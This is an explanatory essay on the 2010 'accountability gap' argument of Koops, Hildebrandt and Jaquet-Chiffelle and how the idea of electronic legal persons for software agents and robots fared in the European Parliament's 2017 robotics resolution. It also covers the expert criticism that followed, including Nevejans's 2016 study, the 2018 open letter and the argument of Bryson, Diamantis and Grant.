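# The accountability gap argument of Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle and the debate on electronic persons

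## What did Koops and his co-authors argue in 2010?

An accountability gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, or when the victim has no practical way of finding the person who should be. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about what to do in such cases. One proposal is to hold the machine itself responsible by giving it a legal status of its own, as the law does for companies. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) reviewed that discussion and set out a sequence of legal responses. Seven years later, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons".

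Bert-Jaap Koops was a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, Mireille Hildebrandt a legal philosopher working in Rotterdam and Brussels, and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle a mathematician who taught cryptology in Bern. They worked together in FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), an EU-funded research network of universities, companies and public bodies. Because the network studied online identity, the article covers eBay pseudonyms and game avatars as well as software agents and robots. FIDIS's report *New (Id)entities and the Law* (2008) had already examined pseudonyms, avatars and software agents case by case, mainly under continental European law. The text of the article first appeared in April 2009 in another FIDIS report, *Bridging the accountability gap*, and Koops and colleagues published it in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*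 in 2010.

The argument uses three legal terms. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Every human being has it, and legal systems also give it to associations, companies, trust funds and even ships. A ship's personhood lets people settle claims arising from its voyages, with humans speaking for it in court, even though the ship cannot think or feel. The principal is the human or company on whose behalf a software agent or robot acts. Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault, though the victim must still show what caused the harm.

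Koops and colleagues divided personhood into two grades. Limited personhood covers civil matters, such as making contracts and paying damages. Full personhood adds criminal responsibility and fundamental rights. Limited personhood might be sensible for a machine even if full personhood would be absurd, and much of the article is about distinguishing the two.

### Distance between the machine and its principal

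Koops and his co-authors worried that software agents were acting further and further away from the people who use them, both physically and because users no longer decided the details of what the agents did. The law still required somebody to trace the human or company behind the act.

Several different problems follow from this. One is working out who is liable. When a software agent adapts to its surroundings and does something nobody told it to do, its programmer, seller and user can each blame the others, and existing doctrine may not settle who is right. Another problem is enforcement. The person using an eBay pseudonym is clearly liable, but finding out who that is and suing them in the country where they live may cost more than the sum in dispute. Koops and his co-authors also raise a possibility they found hard to imagine in 2010, that a machine might one day become self-conscious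 and act intentionally. Courts would then have to ask whether it could commit crimes and claim rights.

Grouping all these problems under one heading is unhelpful because they need different remedies. A public register linking every agent to its owner would largely solve the enforcement problem, but would not settle whether the owner should pay. A rule that the owner always pays would settle that question, but would not help when nobody can trace the owner. Neither measure addresses machine consciousness.

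Koops and his co-authors distinguish three terms that other writers tend to confuse. An automatic agent follows a predefined program. An autonomic agent can change its own program to reach a goal better, so its actions are not fully predictable. The word comes from IBM's name for computer systems that configure and repair themselves. An autonomous agent sets its own aims and can reflect on what it does, which requires self-consciousness, and so far only humans qualify. The accountability gap described in 2010 concerns autonomic agents and does not depend on any claim about minds.

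Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle admitted that the lower boundary, where systems begin to count as autonomic, is blurry. A fixed program that draws on random input can be as hard to predict as one that rewrites itself, and the decision to call a system autonomic may come down to an arbitrary threshold. They thought this mattered little for limited personhood, where the only question is whether it would be useful. They wanted to defend the upper boundary, between autonomic and autonomous systems, because blame depends on it.

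### Loss of control and loss of cause

The phrase "accountability gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explained that people hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual. The user is responsible for what happens if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

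Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting and money is lost. No operator gave a wrong command. The manufacturer sold a sound algorithm, but the elevator had since adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do. The error was not a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought that blaming either the operator or the manufacturer would offend our sense of justice.

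The elevator example is a good one, though it proves less than it may seem to. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers. The argument also concerns what it is fair to blame people for, and under strict liability a legal system can make a company pay for harm it could not control, without blaming the company.

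In a later German dissertation, the work that Koops and his co-authors quote, Matthias went further and argued that future machines could carry legal responsibility themselves. They could earn money, manage a bank account, take out insurance and pay damages. Koops and his co-authors found this convincing for contracts and, up to a point, for tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm). They did not accept the suggestion that punishing a machine could be useful because it would satisfy the victim. In their view, this was a misreading of what retribution means in criminal law.

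They took a different problem, and a remedy, from the American lawyer Curtis Karnow. Negligence law makes people pay for harm of a kind they could reasonably have foreseen. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) described an imaginary air traffic system, Alef, in which many programs from many sources work together and keep changing. Alef might mistake a near collision, in which an aircraft suddenly loses height, for a fuel problem. Everyone expects such a system to fail somehow, but nobody can foresee this particular failure. The programs that contributed to it may also have changed or vanished by the time a court examines it, so the judge cannot identify the "proximate cause", the one cause among many that the law treats as decisive.

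Karnow proposed an insurance scheme that he named the Turing Registry. A developer would submit an agent for certification and pay a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence, on the theory that more capable agents are riskier. The registry would put an encrypted mark in the program, and airlines, hotels and other sites would refuse agents without the mark. When something went wrong, the registry would pay if a certified agent had in fact been involved, without inquiring into fault or proximate cause.

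This scheme does not need legal personhood, and Karnow thought that blaming the programs would achieve nothing. Koops and his co-authors pointed out that strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove proximate cause, so a victim of Alef could lose even under a strict rule. Insurance that pays whenever a program was involved avoids this problem. However, they doubted that any register could keep track of an agent with no stable boundaries.

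The rest of their review covered arguments for some form of personhood. Solum, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), asked whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, managing property for somebody else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), argued that when a computer negotiates a deal its owner knows nothing about, it is a fiction to say that the owner made it. Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, working from German law, proposed an "e-Person" modelled on a limited company, which would be listed in a public register with a stated limit on its liability. Gunther Teubner, a jurist with a sociological approach, treated personhood as a way for society to deal with things whose behaviour it cannot predict, whether or not they have minds.

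### The three stages

Koops and colleagues arranged the possible responses as a sequence over time, with some overlap between the stages.

For the short term, they recommended extending existing law. Courts can treat a software agent as a tool and hold that its owner's general intention to trade through it is sufficient for each contract it makes. This gives the other party someone to sue, but it also binds owners to deals they could neither foresee nor control. Koops and his co-authors feared that this risk would discourage people from using agents that are on the whole useful. Legislators can reduce the risk with special rules on when an agent's contracts are valid and who is liable for them. An owner can also set up a company to act as the agent's principal, which caps the loss without any change in the law.

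For the middle term, once unpredictable agents come to seem too risky for businesses or consumers, Koops and his co-authors suggested strict liability and a public register. The simplest register would only tell people who is behind an agent. Another version would also give them a claim on insurance when a registered agent goes wrong, much like the funds that compensate victims of harms that can't be traced to a particular cause. Koops and his co-authors say a register might be accompanied by a further step, limited personhood. The agent itself would then be strictly liable for its contracts and accidents, outside the moral and criminal sphere. It could earn a small commission on each transaction for its principal and use that money, probably together with insurance, to pay damages or administrative fines.

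Koops and his co-authors said this would not be trivial, because somebody would have to decide which claims against an agent are admissible and which court hears the case when the agent or the claimant disagrees. They also considered limited personhood as a form of protection, for instance to guard the commercial reputation of a well-known pseudonym, but thought current law could probably provide that protection already. They saw good reasons against giving limited personhood to robot pets.

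The long-term stage is full personhood, which they thought would require a machine to develop self-consciousness, so that when others called it to account it could reflect on its actions as its own. Only then would criminal guilt make sense, along with what they call "posthuman" rights, the equivalents of human rights for beings that are not human. They treated how to tell whether a machine meets this standard as a separate question and left it open. They thought such a being, if one ever appeared, might well emerge from a network of interacting programs and need not look like a robot with a face.

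### A camera above the price limit

The article illustrates the first two stages with one example. A software bug causes an agent to buy a camera for more than the agent's owner allowed. The contract might be void, since nobody intended to buy at that price, or the owner might have to pay and then try to recover the money from the agent's producer, programmer or seller.

The authors give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the limit is €300 and the agent orders a camera for €900 from a web shop that ships before payment. The camera will resell for €750 once opened.

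Under the first stage, a court treats the agent as a tool and upholds the contract, so the owner pays €900 for a camera he did not want. If he resells it, he loses €150, which he can try to recover from whoever he can prove was responsible for the bug. If the court instead finds that there was no intention to buy, the owner returns the camera and the shop bears the €150 loss.

This assumes that the shop can find the owner. If the agent's data don't identify him, or if they point to another country where tracing and suing him would cost €1,500, a sensible shop will give up and accept the €900 loss, even though its claim is valid.

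Now suppose that the agent is registered and has limited personhood. It has spent €20,000 for its owner at a commission of 1 per cent, so it holds €200, and it carries insurance for up to €5,000. The shop finds the agent in the register and claims €900, of which €200 comes from the agent's account and €700 from the insurer. Nobody has to find the owner. In an economic sense he has still paid, gradually, through the commissions and, if he pays it, the insurance premium. If the register had also stated the €300 limit, the shop could have checked it and refused the order.

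The arrangement works less well when the loss is large. If the bug had produced an order for twenty cameras, costing €18,000 in total, the shop would recover €5,200 and lose €12,800, assuming that the agent's liability replaces the owner's and that the cameras are gone. If the agent were treated as a tool, the shop could pursue the owner for the whole sum. On these terms, limited personhood protects shops when owners vanish, but it also shields owners from liability for what their agents do, at the shops' expense.

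Koops and his co-authors were most troubled by the case where the shop cannot tell which agent placed the order. Karnow had warned that mobile programs may copy and alter themselves until nobody can identify them. Without a register entry, the shop has no account or insurance policy to claim on. It may be worse off than before, because the owner can say that the agent was the liable party, or that he never gave anyone reason to think the purchase was made in his name.

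Little of the benefit in the single-camera case comes from personhood. Under a register with compulsory insurance and no personhood, the shop would also have received its €900, all of it from the insurer. Personhood adds a party to the contract and a cap on the owner's loss, but a company set up to hold the agent provides both. Koops and colleagues did not make this comparison in detail, although they wrote that the real question was whether limited personhood has added value over other legal solutions.

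### How far the authors committed themselves

In 2010, Koops and his co-authors argued that interpreting and extending existing law seemed to work "well enough" for the agents of the day, and that limited personhood was not yet necessary. They expected problems later, when existing doctrines might no longer be adequate for more autonomic agents, but this was a forecast, and they cited no case in which a court had been unable to apply existing law.

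They had reservations about limited personhood even for that later time. An entity that cannot act intentionally will always need humans to represent it in court. Someone might also use its status to claim human rights for it, which they thought made no sense for a thing without consciousness or goals of its own. They argued that the agent would owe damages for an accident, but that criminal liability should fall on another legal subject capable of autonomous action: a human being, a company or a public body. This leaves part of Matthias's gap open. If no human had enough control over the machine to deserve blame, making the machine liable for damages still leaves no one to hold responsible for the crime.

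Koops and his co-authors supported limited personhood more strongly in some passages than in others. The 2008 FIDIS report found no need for it, even in a form restricted to contracts and civil damages, but considered that it might become useful as technology developed. In the summary of the 2009 FIDIS report, they conclude in their own name that limited personhood with strict liability is, sooner or later, "probably a good solution" for autonomic entities, and perhaps sooner for software agents. In the conclusion of the same report, and again in the journal article, they attribute nearly the same statement to "the majority view in the literature" and say for themselves only that it "might be useful" to treat such agents as entities with certain rights and duties.

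The majority also deserves some caution, because it comes from an in-depth review of six works or pairs of works considered the most important, not from a count of opinions. Nearly all were by people who had set out to ask whether machines could be persons. Koops and his co-authors classified Solum, Allen and Widdison, and Wettig and Zehendner as favouring limited personhood; Matthias, and perhaps Teubner, as going further; and Karnow as preferring insurance. Lawyers who saw no need for a new kind of person had less reason to write on the subject, so they were less likely to appear in the review. The fairest reading is that Koops and his co-authors thought limited personhood a likely eventual solution for software agents, mainly in contracting, and did not ask any legislature to enact it.

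## How did the idea of electronic persons reach the European Parliament, and did the 2010 article play a part?

The earliest documents leading towards Parliament's 2017 resolution come from EU-funded robotics projects. In 2012, members of one such project, euRobotics, drafted a green paper (a document meant to open a policy discussion) on the legal issues robots raise. Jan-Philipp Günther, who worked on it, published a paper with several colleagues that year on "electronic personhood", four years before the parliamentary draft to which the term is often credited. The idea goes back further, to Wettig and Zehendner's "e-Person".

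A second project, RoboLaw, is a more direct link to Parliament. Erica Palmerini, a specialist in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated the project, and Koops and Tilburg University took part. In September 2014 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a workshop on upcoming questions of EU law. Palmerini and her Pisa colleague Andrea Bertolini contributed the analysis of robotics, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014).

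### The 2014 analysis

Bertolini and Palmerini were sceptical of a special law of robots. They thought a vacuum cleaner, a surgical robot and a driverless car had too little in common for one set of rules. They proposed a different remedy for each kind of machine. For driverless cars, they suggested building on motor insurance. For robotic limbs, they preferred a no-fault fund, partly because there would be too few users for a normal insurance market. A patient injured by a surgical robot could sue the hospital, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

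Personhood came up only for personal care robots, such as machines that help elderly people at home and fetch their shopping. Bertolini, who wrote this part, expected some effects of these robots to be unforeseeable. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer was strictly liable for defective products, but could escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. The producer might therefore not be liable for an unforeseeable failure, and the user would in any case struggle to prove that the robot had malfunctioned.

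Bertolini proposed requiring a recording device in the robot and, in some cases, treating the robot as a legal person, as the law treats a corporation. Someone would give it capital to meet its obligations. If customers paid a fee for its services, part could go to the owner as a dividend and the rest could cover damages. The robot could also carry out transactions it was expressly authorized to make, such as a sale. Bertolini described legal personhood as a policy choice that would shield the humans behind the machine, and conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results. The proposal did not imply that the robot had any special inner quality.

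This proposal is close to the limited personhood of the 2010 article. Both include a machine that earns its own money, and the proposal makes the same concession about insurance that the camera example suggests. The proposal was a small part of a long paper and was offered for one class of robot.

### From Delvaux's draft to the resolution

Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the committee's rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting its report. Her first version went much further than the 2014 analysis. In *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, Delvaux (2016) wrote that it was increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. She wanted new rules on how a machine could be held partly or entirely responsible for its actions. She suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become electronic persons "with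 specific rights and obligations", including the duty to compensate for any damage they caused.

The committee approved her report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*. Delvaux was already describing the aim more modestly. In the committee's press release, *Robots* (European Parliament, 2017), she said that the law should ensure robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

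The wording also became more modest. In *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the version that Delvaux (2017) tabled for the full Parliament, members dropped the passage on holding a machine responsible. They asked instead whether new rules were needed to clarify the liability of the "various actors" when nobody could trace the cause to a particular human. They also cut a passage asking whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, and changed the description of robots' decisions from "independent" to "quasi-independent".

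The European Parliament adopted the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. Delvaux's draft had proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. The adopted text reversed this, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. Members also added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

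Parliament has published two results for the final vote. In its press release that afternoon, the European Parliament (2017) gave 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Insurance Journal (2017) printed those figures. A summary in Parliament's database of procedures, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The totals differ by five members, so reclassifying abstentions can't explain the discrepancy. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists 28 roll-call votes on the report, the last on the whole resolution, and the second set of figures may belong to one of the others. The press release is probably right. Excluding abstentions, about 76 per cent of members voted in favour on the first count and 77 per cent on the second.

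That majority approved a text of 68 paragraphs on subjects from drones to medical implants, so the vote is poor evidence of how many members wanted electronic persons. Delvaux was disappointed with the result, though not over liability. Insurance Journal reported her complaint that members had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. The adopted text left out both her draft's request that governments think seriously about a general basic income and the committee version's mention of a possible tax on robots' work.

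### The six options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59, the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions when assessing the impact of a future law. Electronic persons were one of the six examples it gave, which the Commission could combine.

Option (a) would require producers or owners of specific categories of robots to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners do. Elsewhere in the resolution, members said that, unlike motor insurance, which covers human mistakes, a scheme for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

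Option (b) concerns a compensation fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation where insurance did not cover the damage, but the sentence gives no second purpose. This is because members removed the one in Delvaux's draft, which was to allow financial operations in the robot's interest, including investments, donations and payments to the robot for its services.

Under option (c), manufacturers, programmers, owners or users would benefit from limited liability if they contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. Option (d) leaves open whether there should be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether people should pay into it once, when the robot goes on the market, or regularly during its lifetime.

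Option (e) is a public register. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limit of the fund's liability for damage to property. The restriction to property matters because, in another paragraph, members insisted that no future law should limit compensation for other kinds of damage merely because a machine had caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a care robot's fund is liable for property damage up to €50,000. If the robot starts a fire that destroys a neighbour's furniture worth €80,000, the neighbour may recover only €50,000. If it injures the neighbour, causing the same loss, the limit does not apply. Members did not specify who would pay the remaining €30,000 if the fund could pay only €50,000 for the injury.

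Under option (f), the law would eventually give robots a status of their own. The most advanced autonomous machines, at a minimum, could then become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. Members had removed the draft's reference to specific rights and obligations and added the words "in the long run" and "possibly".

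These cuts leave an electronic person with a duty to pay but no obvious means of paying. The draft would have let the robot build up money from its own services. Under the adopted text, it would depend on insurance or a fund that humans had paid into under the earlier options, and a victim could claim from either even if the robot were not a legal person.

Members were firmer about some of these measures than others. In an annex setting out what the requested law should contain, they recommended a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a back-up fund. The annex's recommendations on civil liability do not include electronic persons. The resolution was not binding. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, but as EU Reporter explained, the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons.

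### Paragraph 59 beside the 2010 proposal

The table compares the 2010 article's second stage, for the middle term, with Delvaux's draft and the adopted resolution, including the paragraphs around paragraph 59.

| | Koops and colleagues, second stage | Delvaux, draft of 2016 | European Parliament, resolution of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Recommended | The general rule | The Commission to choose between this and a "risk management approach" |
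| Register | Identifies who is behind an agent | Links a robot to its fund, contributors and liability limit | As in the draft |
| Insurance or fund | Possible addition to the register | Compulsory insurance, with a fund behind it | The same, with insurance for specific categories of robots |
| Machine's own income | Small commission on each transaction | Payments for services, which could go into the fund | Removed |
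| Personhood | Possible further step, for civil matters only | "Specific rights and obligations" | "In the long run", with a duty to make good damage |
| Machines covered | Mainly software agents | Robots with a physical support | Robots with "at least a minor physical support" |

The "risk management approach" would place liability on whoever could minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not they had been negligent.

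The two proposals describe much the same problem. Members worried about robots that learn from their own experience and so behave unpredictably, and they defined a robot's autonomy as "purely technological". These robots are autonomic in the 2010 article's terms, because nobody attributes self-consciousness to them. Option (f) therefore belongs with the article's second stage, although the phrase "in the long run" might suggest the third. Members did not propose criminal liability or human rights for robots.

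The largest difference is in the kind of machine each considered. Koops and his co-authors had mainly software agents in mind. Parliament did mention machines that negotiate and conclude contracts, and considered that the traditional rules could not apply to them, but it asked for a definition of smart robots that requires at least a small physical body. The program that bought a camera above its owner's price limit would probably not meet that definition.

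The proposals also differ on existing law, which Koops and his co-authors had found adequate for the time being. Parliament accepted that existing liability rules apply to damage by robots, and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable. But it also asserted that traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who should pay. These statements are hard to reconcile, since an owner who is strictly liable has to pay however autonomous the robot is. Members gave no example of a victim who had gone without compensation.

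### Did the article influence Parliament?

No citation shows that the 2010 article played a part. The eight footnotes to Parliament's resolution refer to EU legislation, another parliamentary text, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and the Schuman Declaration of 1950. The only study that members listed among their starting points was Parliament's own, on the ethics of cyber-physical systems. Delvaux cited no scholarship in her draft motion or its annex. This is weak evidence that the article had no influence, since a rapporteur can use an idea in a parliamentary resolution without citing its source.

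The 2014 analysis is better evidence because it has academic footnotes. Bertolini and Palmerini knew other work by Koops and Hildebrandt. They cited an article by Mark Gasson and Koops on attacks against human implants, and a chapter from a book on autonomic computing that Hildebrandt had co-edited. Both references are in parts that Palmerini wrote. Bertolini's footnote on legal personhood cites a legal dictionary, *The Oxford Companion to Law*, and the 2010 article is not in the reference list. The analysis cites the 2012 green paper to support the argument that the law should not treat all robots alike, not as an authority for robot personhood.

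The idea could instead have spread through personal contact. Koops worked with the Pisa lawyers in RoboLaw, and in 2017 he published an article with Ronald Leenes, Palmerini, Bertolini and others on the regulation of robotics. Someone else in that group very likely knew of *Bridging the Accountability Gap*. But that wouldn't show that they took a proposal from it, because the shared features have other possible sources. The register with a stated liability limit, the insurance scheme and the machine with its own earnings came from Wettig and Zehendner, Karnow and Matthias, so a later writer could have found them there. A lawyer who started from the analogy with a company would arrive at capital, registration and limited liability without reading any of them.

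If Delvaux or her advisers had worked from the article, one would expect to find ideas or terms peculiar to it. The best candidates are the sequence of three stages, the distinction between autonomic and autonomous agents, and the phrase "accountability gap". Parliament used none of them in the resolution's provisions on liability, and it described as "autonomous" the very machines that Koops and his co-authors had called "autonomic". The most unusual feature the article shares with Delvaux's draft is the idea of a machine with its own income. The 2014 analysis is a likelier source for that idea, since her committee had requested it less than two years before the draft, although she cited neither.

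The similarity therefore does not prove influence. Indirect influence through RoboLaw is plausible, but the documents are equally consistent with two groups of European lawyers drawing separately on the same earlier proposals.

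## Why did experts oppose electronic persons, and do their objections defeat the 2010 argument?

The first detailed criticism of electronic persons came from a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had requested. Nathalie Nevejans, a lawyer at the University of Artois, completed the study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, in October 2016, while Delvaux's draft was still before the committee. She called the idea of giving robots legal personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" (Nevejans, 2016).

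Her main argument was a dilemma. A company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, making it an electronic person is elaborate and achieves nothing. If no human does, a machine without a will or consciousness would have to act in law on its own, which she thought impossible and likely to remain so for a long time. She added that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would help victims far more.

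Nevejans also objected to giving robots rights. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. The question about salary had some basis in Delvaux's draft, which provided for payments to robots. Members later cut that provision, along with others that Nevejans had criticised. Her study may have influenced them, though they did not cite it in the resolution.

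Nevejans thought the existing law was inadequate. She accepted that it might be hard to apply when nobody could easily trace the damage to human error, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. She was open to strict liability for the humans behind a robot. Her view of the problem was therefore quite close to that of Koops and his co-authors.

### The open letter of April 2018

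By early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first policy paper on AI, and Nevejans feared that the Commission would take up the idea of electronic persons. She wrote an open letter against the idea in March, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) on the RENFORCE Blog, which is published by researchers at Utrecht University. In her appeal for support, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans said that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk and that more than 100 people had already signed.

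Reports give different totals for the letter's signatories because people could keep signing through a website. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and counts 156 signatories. Delcker's Politico article, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018), gives the same number, from 14 countries. Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* puts the count at 162 by 13 April. The total later rose to 220, according to UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, and to 257 on 8 June, the last figure RENFORCE Blog gives.

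The signatories included computer scientists, law professors and company heads, among them Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis signed as an organisation. The list shows that opposition reached well beyond lawyers, but not how common it was among experts, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

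Delvaux replied, accurately, that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. According to Hansens, she said she preferred to hold the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. She was surprised by the criticism because some of the signatories had apparently contributed to the work behind her report. She had also told Delcker that Parliament might eventually decide that electronic personality was "not a good idea".

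### Did lawmakers overrate robots?

The signatories said that the case for electronic persons rested on the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by autonomous, self-learning robots. In the English text printed by Gizmodo, they attributed this claim to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". They also blamed science fiction, sensational press announcements and a superficial understanding of unpredictability. In an interview with Delcker, Sharkey gave the example of Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had appeared at the United Nations and that he thought was misleading politicians.

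The letter gives no worked example of an accident in which a court could identify the person liable, but others supplied some of the missing argument. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning said it was still possible to trace the human involvement in a robot's actions, according to RENFORCE Blog. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, yet nobody holds it legally responsible.

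This is a good reply to Parliament's assertion that traditional rules "will not suffice". It is weaker against the 2010 article, because Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle agreed that existing law was still adequate and only predicted problems later. Their argument also doesn't depend on robots being clever, since even an unsophisticated program, like the one that overspends on a camera, may have an owner who is impossible to find.

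At least one legal difficulty doesn't depend on exaggerating what machines can do. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, describes how German law treats a breach of contract caused by an autonomous software agent. The agent cannot be liable, and neither is its operator if he can show that he did not himself break any contractual duty. The other party then bears the loss. A legislature could close that gap by making the operator liable for what the agent does, so the example supports changing the law but doesn't show that the change should be personhood.

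It is not entirely clear how adequate the signatories thought existing law was. Delcker reports that they argued it was sufficient. In the text in UP Magazine, they do not say this, and they ask for new European rules. Cuddy, in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, also quotes a phrase, "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", that is missing from that text, so more than one version probably circulated. In 2016, Nevejans had taken the weaker position that the law needs work but electronic persons are the wrong remedy.

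### Three models for a robot's legal status

On the legal side, the signatories considered three existing models for a robot's status and rejected each.

The experts said that under the natural person model a robot would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Citizenship was a topical example because Saudi Arabia had made the robot Sophia a citizen in October 2017. James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks that future robots might deserve rights, told Gizmodo that the argument was circular because it amounts to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights.

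The objection that electronic persons would gain human rights, whether or not it is circular, does not apply to limited personhood. Koops and his co-authors proposed a status for contracts and damages, and rejected human rights for anything without consciousness. The text Parliament adopted contained no right to remuneration either. At most, the objection is a warning that somebody might later use a limited status to argue for a fuller one.

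The company model matters more because, as Avila Negri observes in *Robot as Legal Person*, the more pragmatic proposals are guided mainly by the corporation. The signatories rejected it because companies act through the people who run them, whereas a robot, in their view, has nobody in that role. That is wrong about the 2010 proposal, in which every agent has a principal. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle also expected humans to speak for the agent in court. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a later defence of personhood, likewise envisages humans running AI systems as they now run corporations.

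Under the trust model, a human trustee would manage the robot or its fund. In the text given by UP Magazine, the signatories objected that trusts are extremely complex, require specialised skills and would not settle who is liable. They added that a human would remain as a last resort. For limited personhood, having a human manage the fund is a practical advantage, though paying that person could easily cost more than the small sums at stake in online shopping.

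The letter's objections to the company and trust models seem to conflict, since the company model fails for lack of a human and the trust model fails partly because it has one. They make more sense as a short version of the dilemma in Nevejans's study. Limited personhood clearly falls on the side of that dilemma where a human stands behind the machine, so the objection it faces is that an extra legal person is pointless. The letter barely develops this objection.

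### The case made by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had published a more careful argument in 2017. They began by accepting that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. Legal personality is a fiction that a legal system adopts when it is useful, and an entity needs no particular inner qualities to have it. In 1930, for instance, a group of states created the Bank for International Settlements, a company limited by shares that is also a person in international law.

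They also accepted that personality is divisible, so a legislature can grant some rights and duties and withhold others, and they cited the 2010 article with approval on this point. Their precedent was the United Nations, which the International Court of Justice recognised as an international person able to bring claims, without treating it as a state.

A legal person's rights and duties may work differently in practice than on paper. Ecuador gave its ecosystem a constitutional right to respect, which had effect because anyone in the country could sue to enforce it. In 2011 residents used it to stop a road-widening scheme that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a procedure for enforcing them. It took more than half a century to settle that the United Nations could be responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue it.

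Bryson and her co-authors then asked whether personhood for machines would serve the people the law already protects. They saw no moral need for it, because there is no wide agreement that any existing robot has moral claims, and people can choose not to build one that does. They thought the most important practical drawback was that humans could use a robot to escape liability.

Their main example was the International Tin Council, through which states tried to control the world tin market. It ran up debts, the price of tin collapsed and it became insolvent. The creditors sought payment from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors had contracted only with the council. Courts can sometimes look behind a legal person to the people who benefit from it. A tribunal did so in 1926 for the Cayuga, a Native American people who had legal personality in New York but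 not in international law. However, a treaty expressly required that tribunal to apply equity, and courts rarely use this power.

A robot might also be unaccountable itself. If no human were directing it any longer, it would be unclear who should represent it. The law could make its creators put money in its account, but the money could run out, and a court cannot imprison a robot that fails to pay.

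The United Nations is a poor precedent for the 2010 proposal because claimants lack a procedure for suing it, whereas limited personhood is meant to give claimants something to sue. Koops and his co-authors knew they would need rules on jurisdiction and on which claims to admit. A robot with no human behind it falls outside their middle stage. The Tin Council is a much better precedent. Its creditors knew whom they had dealt with and had a valid claim, but the entity that owed them money had none to pay them with.

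### An agent that cannot pay

The 2010 article is fairly clear about where an agent's money would come from (commissions and probably insurance) but less clear about whether the principal remains liable. Koops and colleagues wrote that the agent itself would be responsible for its contracts and mishaps, which suggests that the principal would not be. They also reviewed Wettig and Zehendner's scheme, in which only registered agents would have a cap on liability and an unregistered agent's acts would always count as its owner's.

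Koops and his co-authors did not say what happens when the money runs out. They partly address this in their conclusion by suggesting that a system might qualify for restricted personhood "in as far as it can insure itself against liability". They set no minimum sum and did not say who should check.

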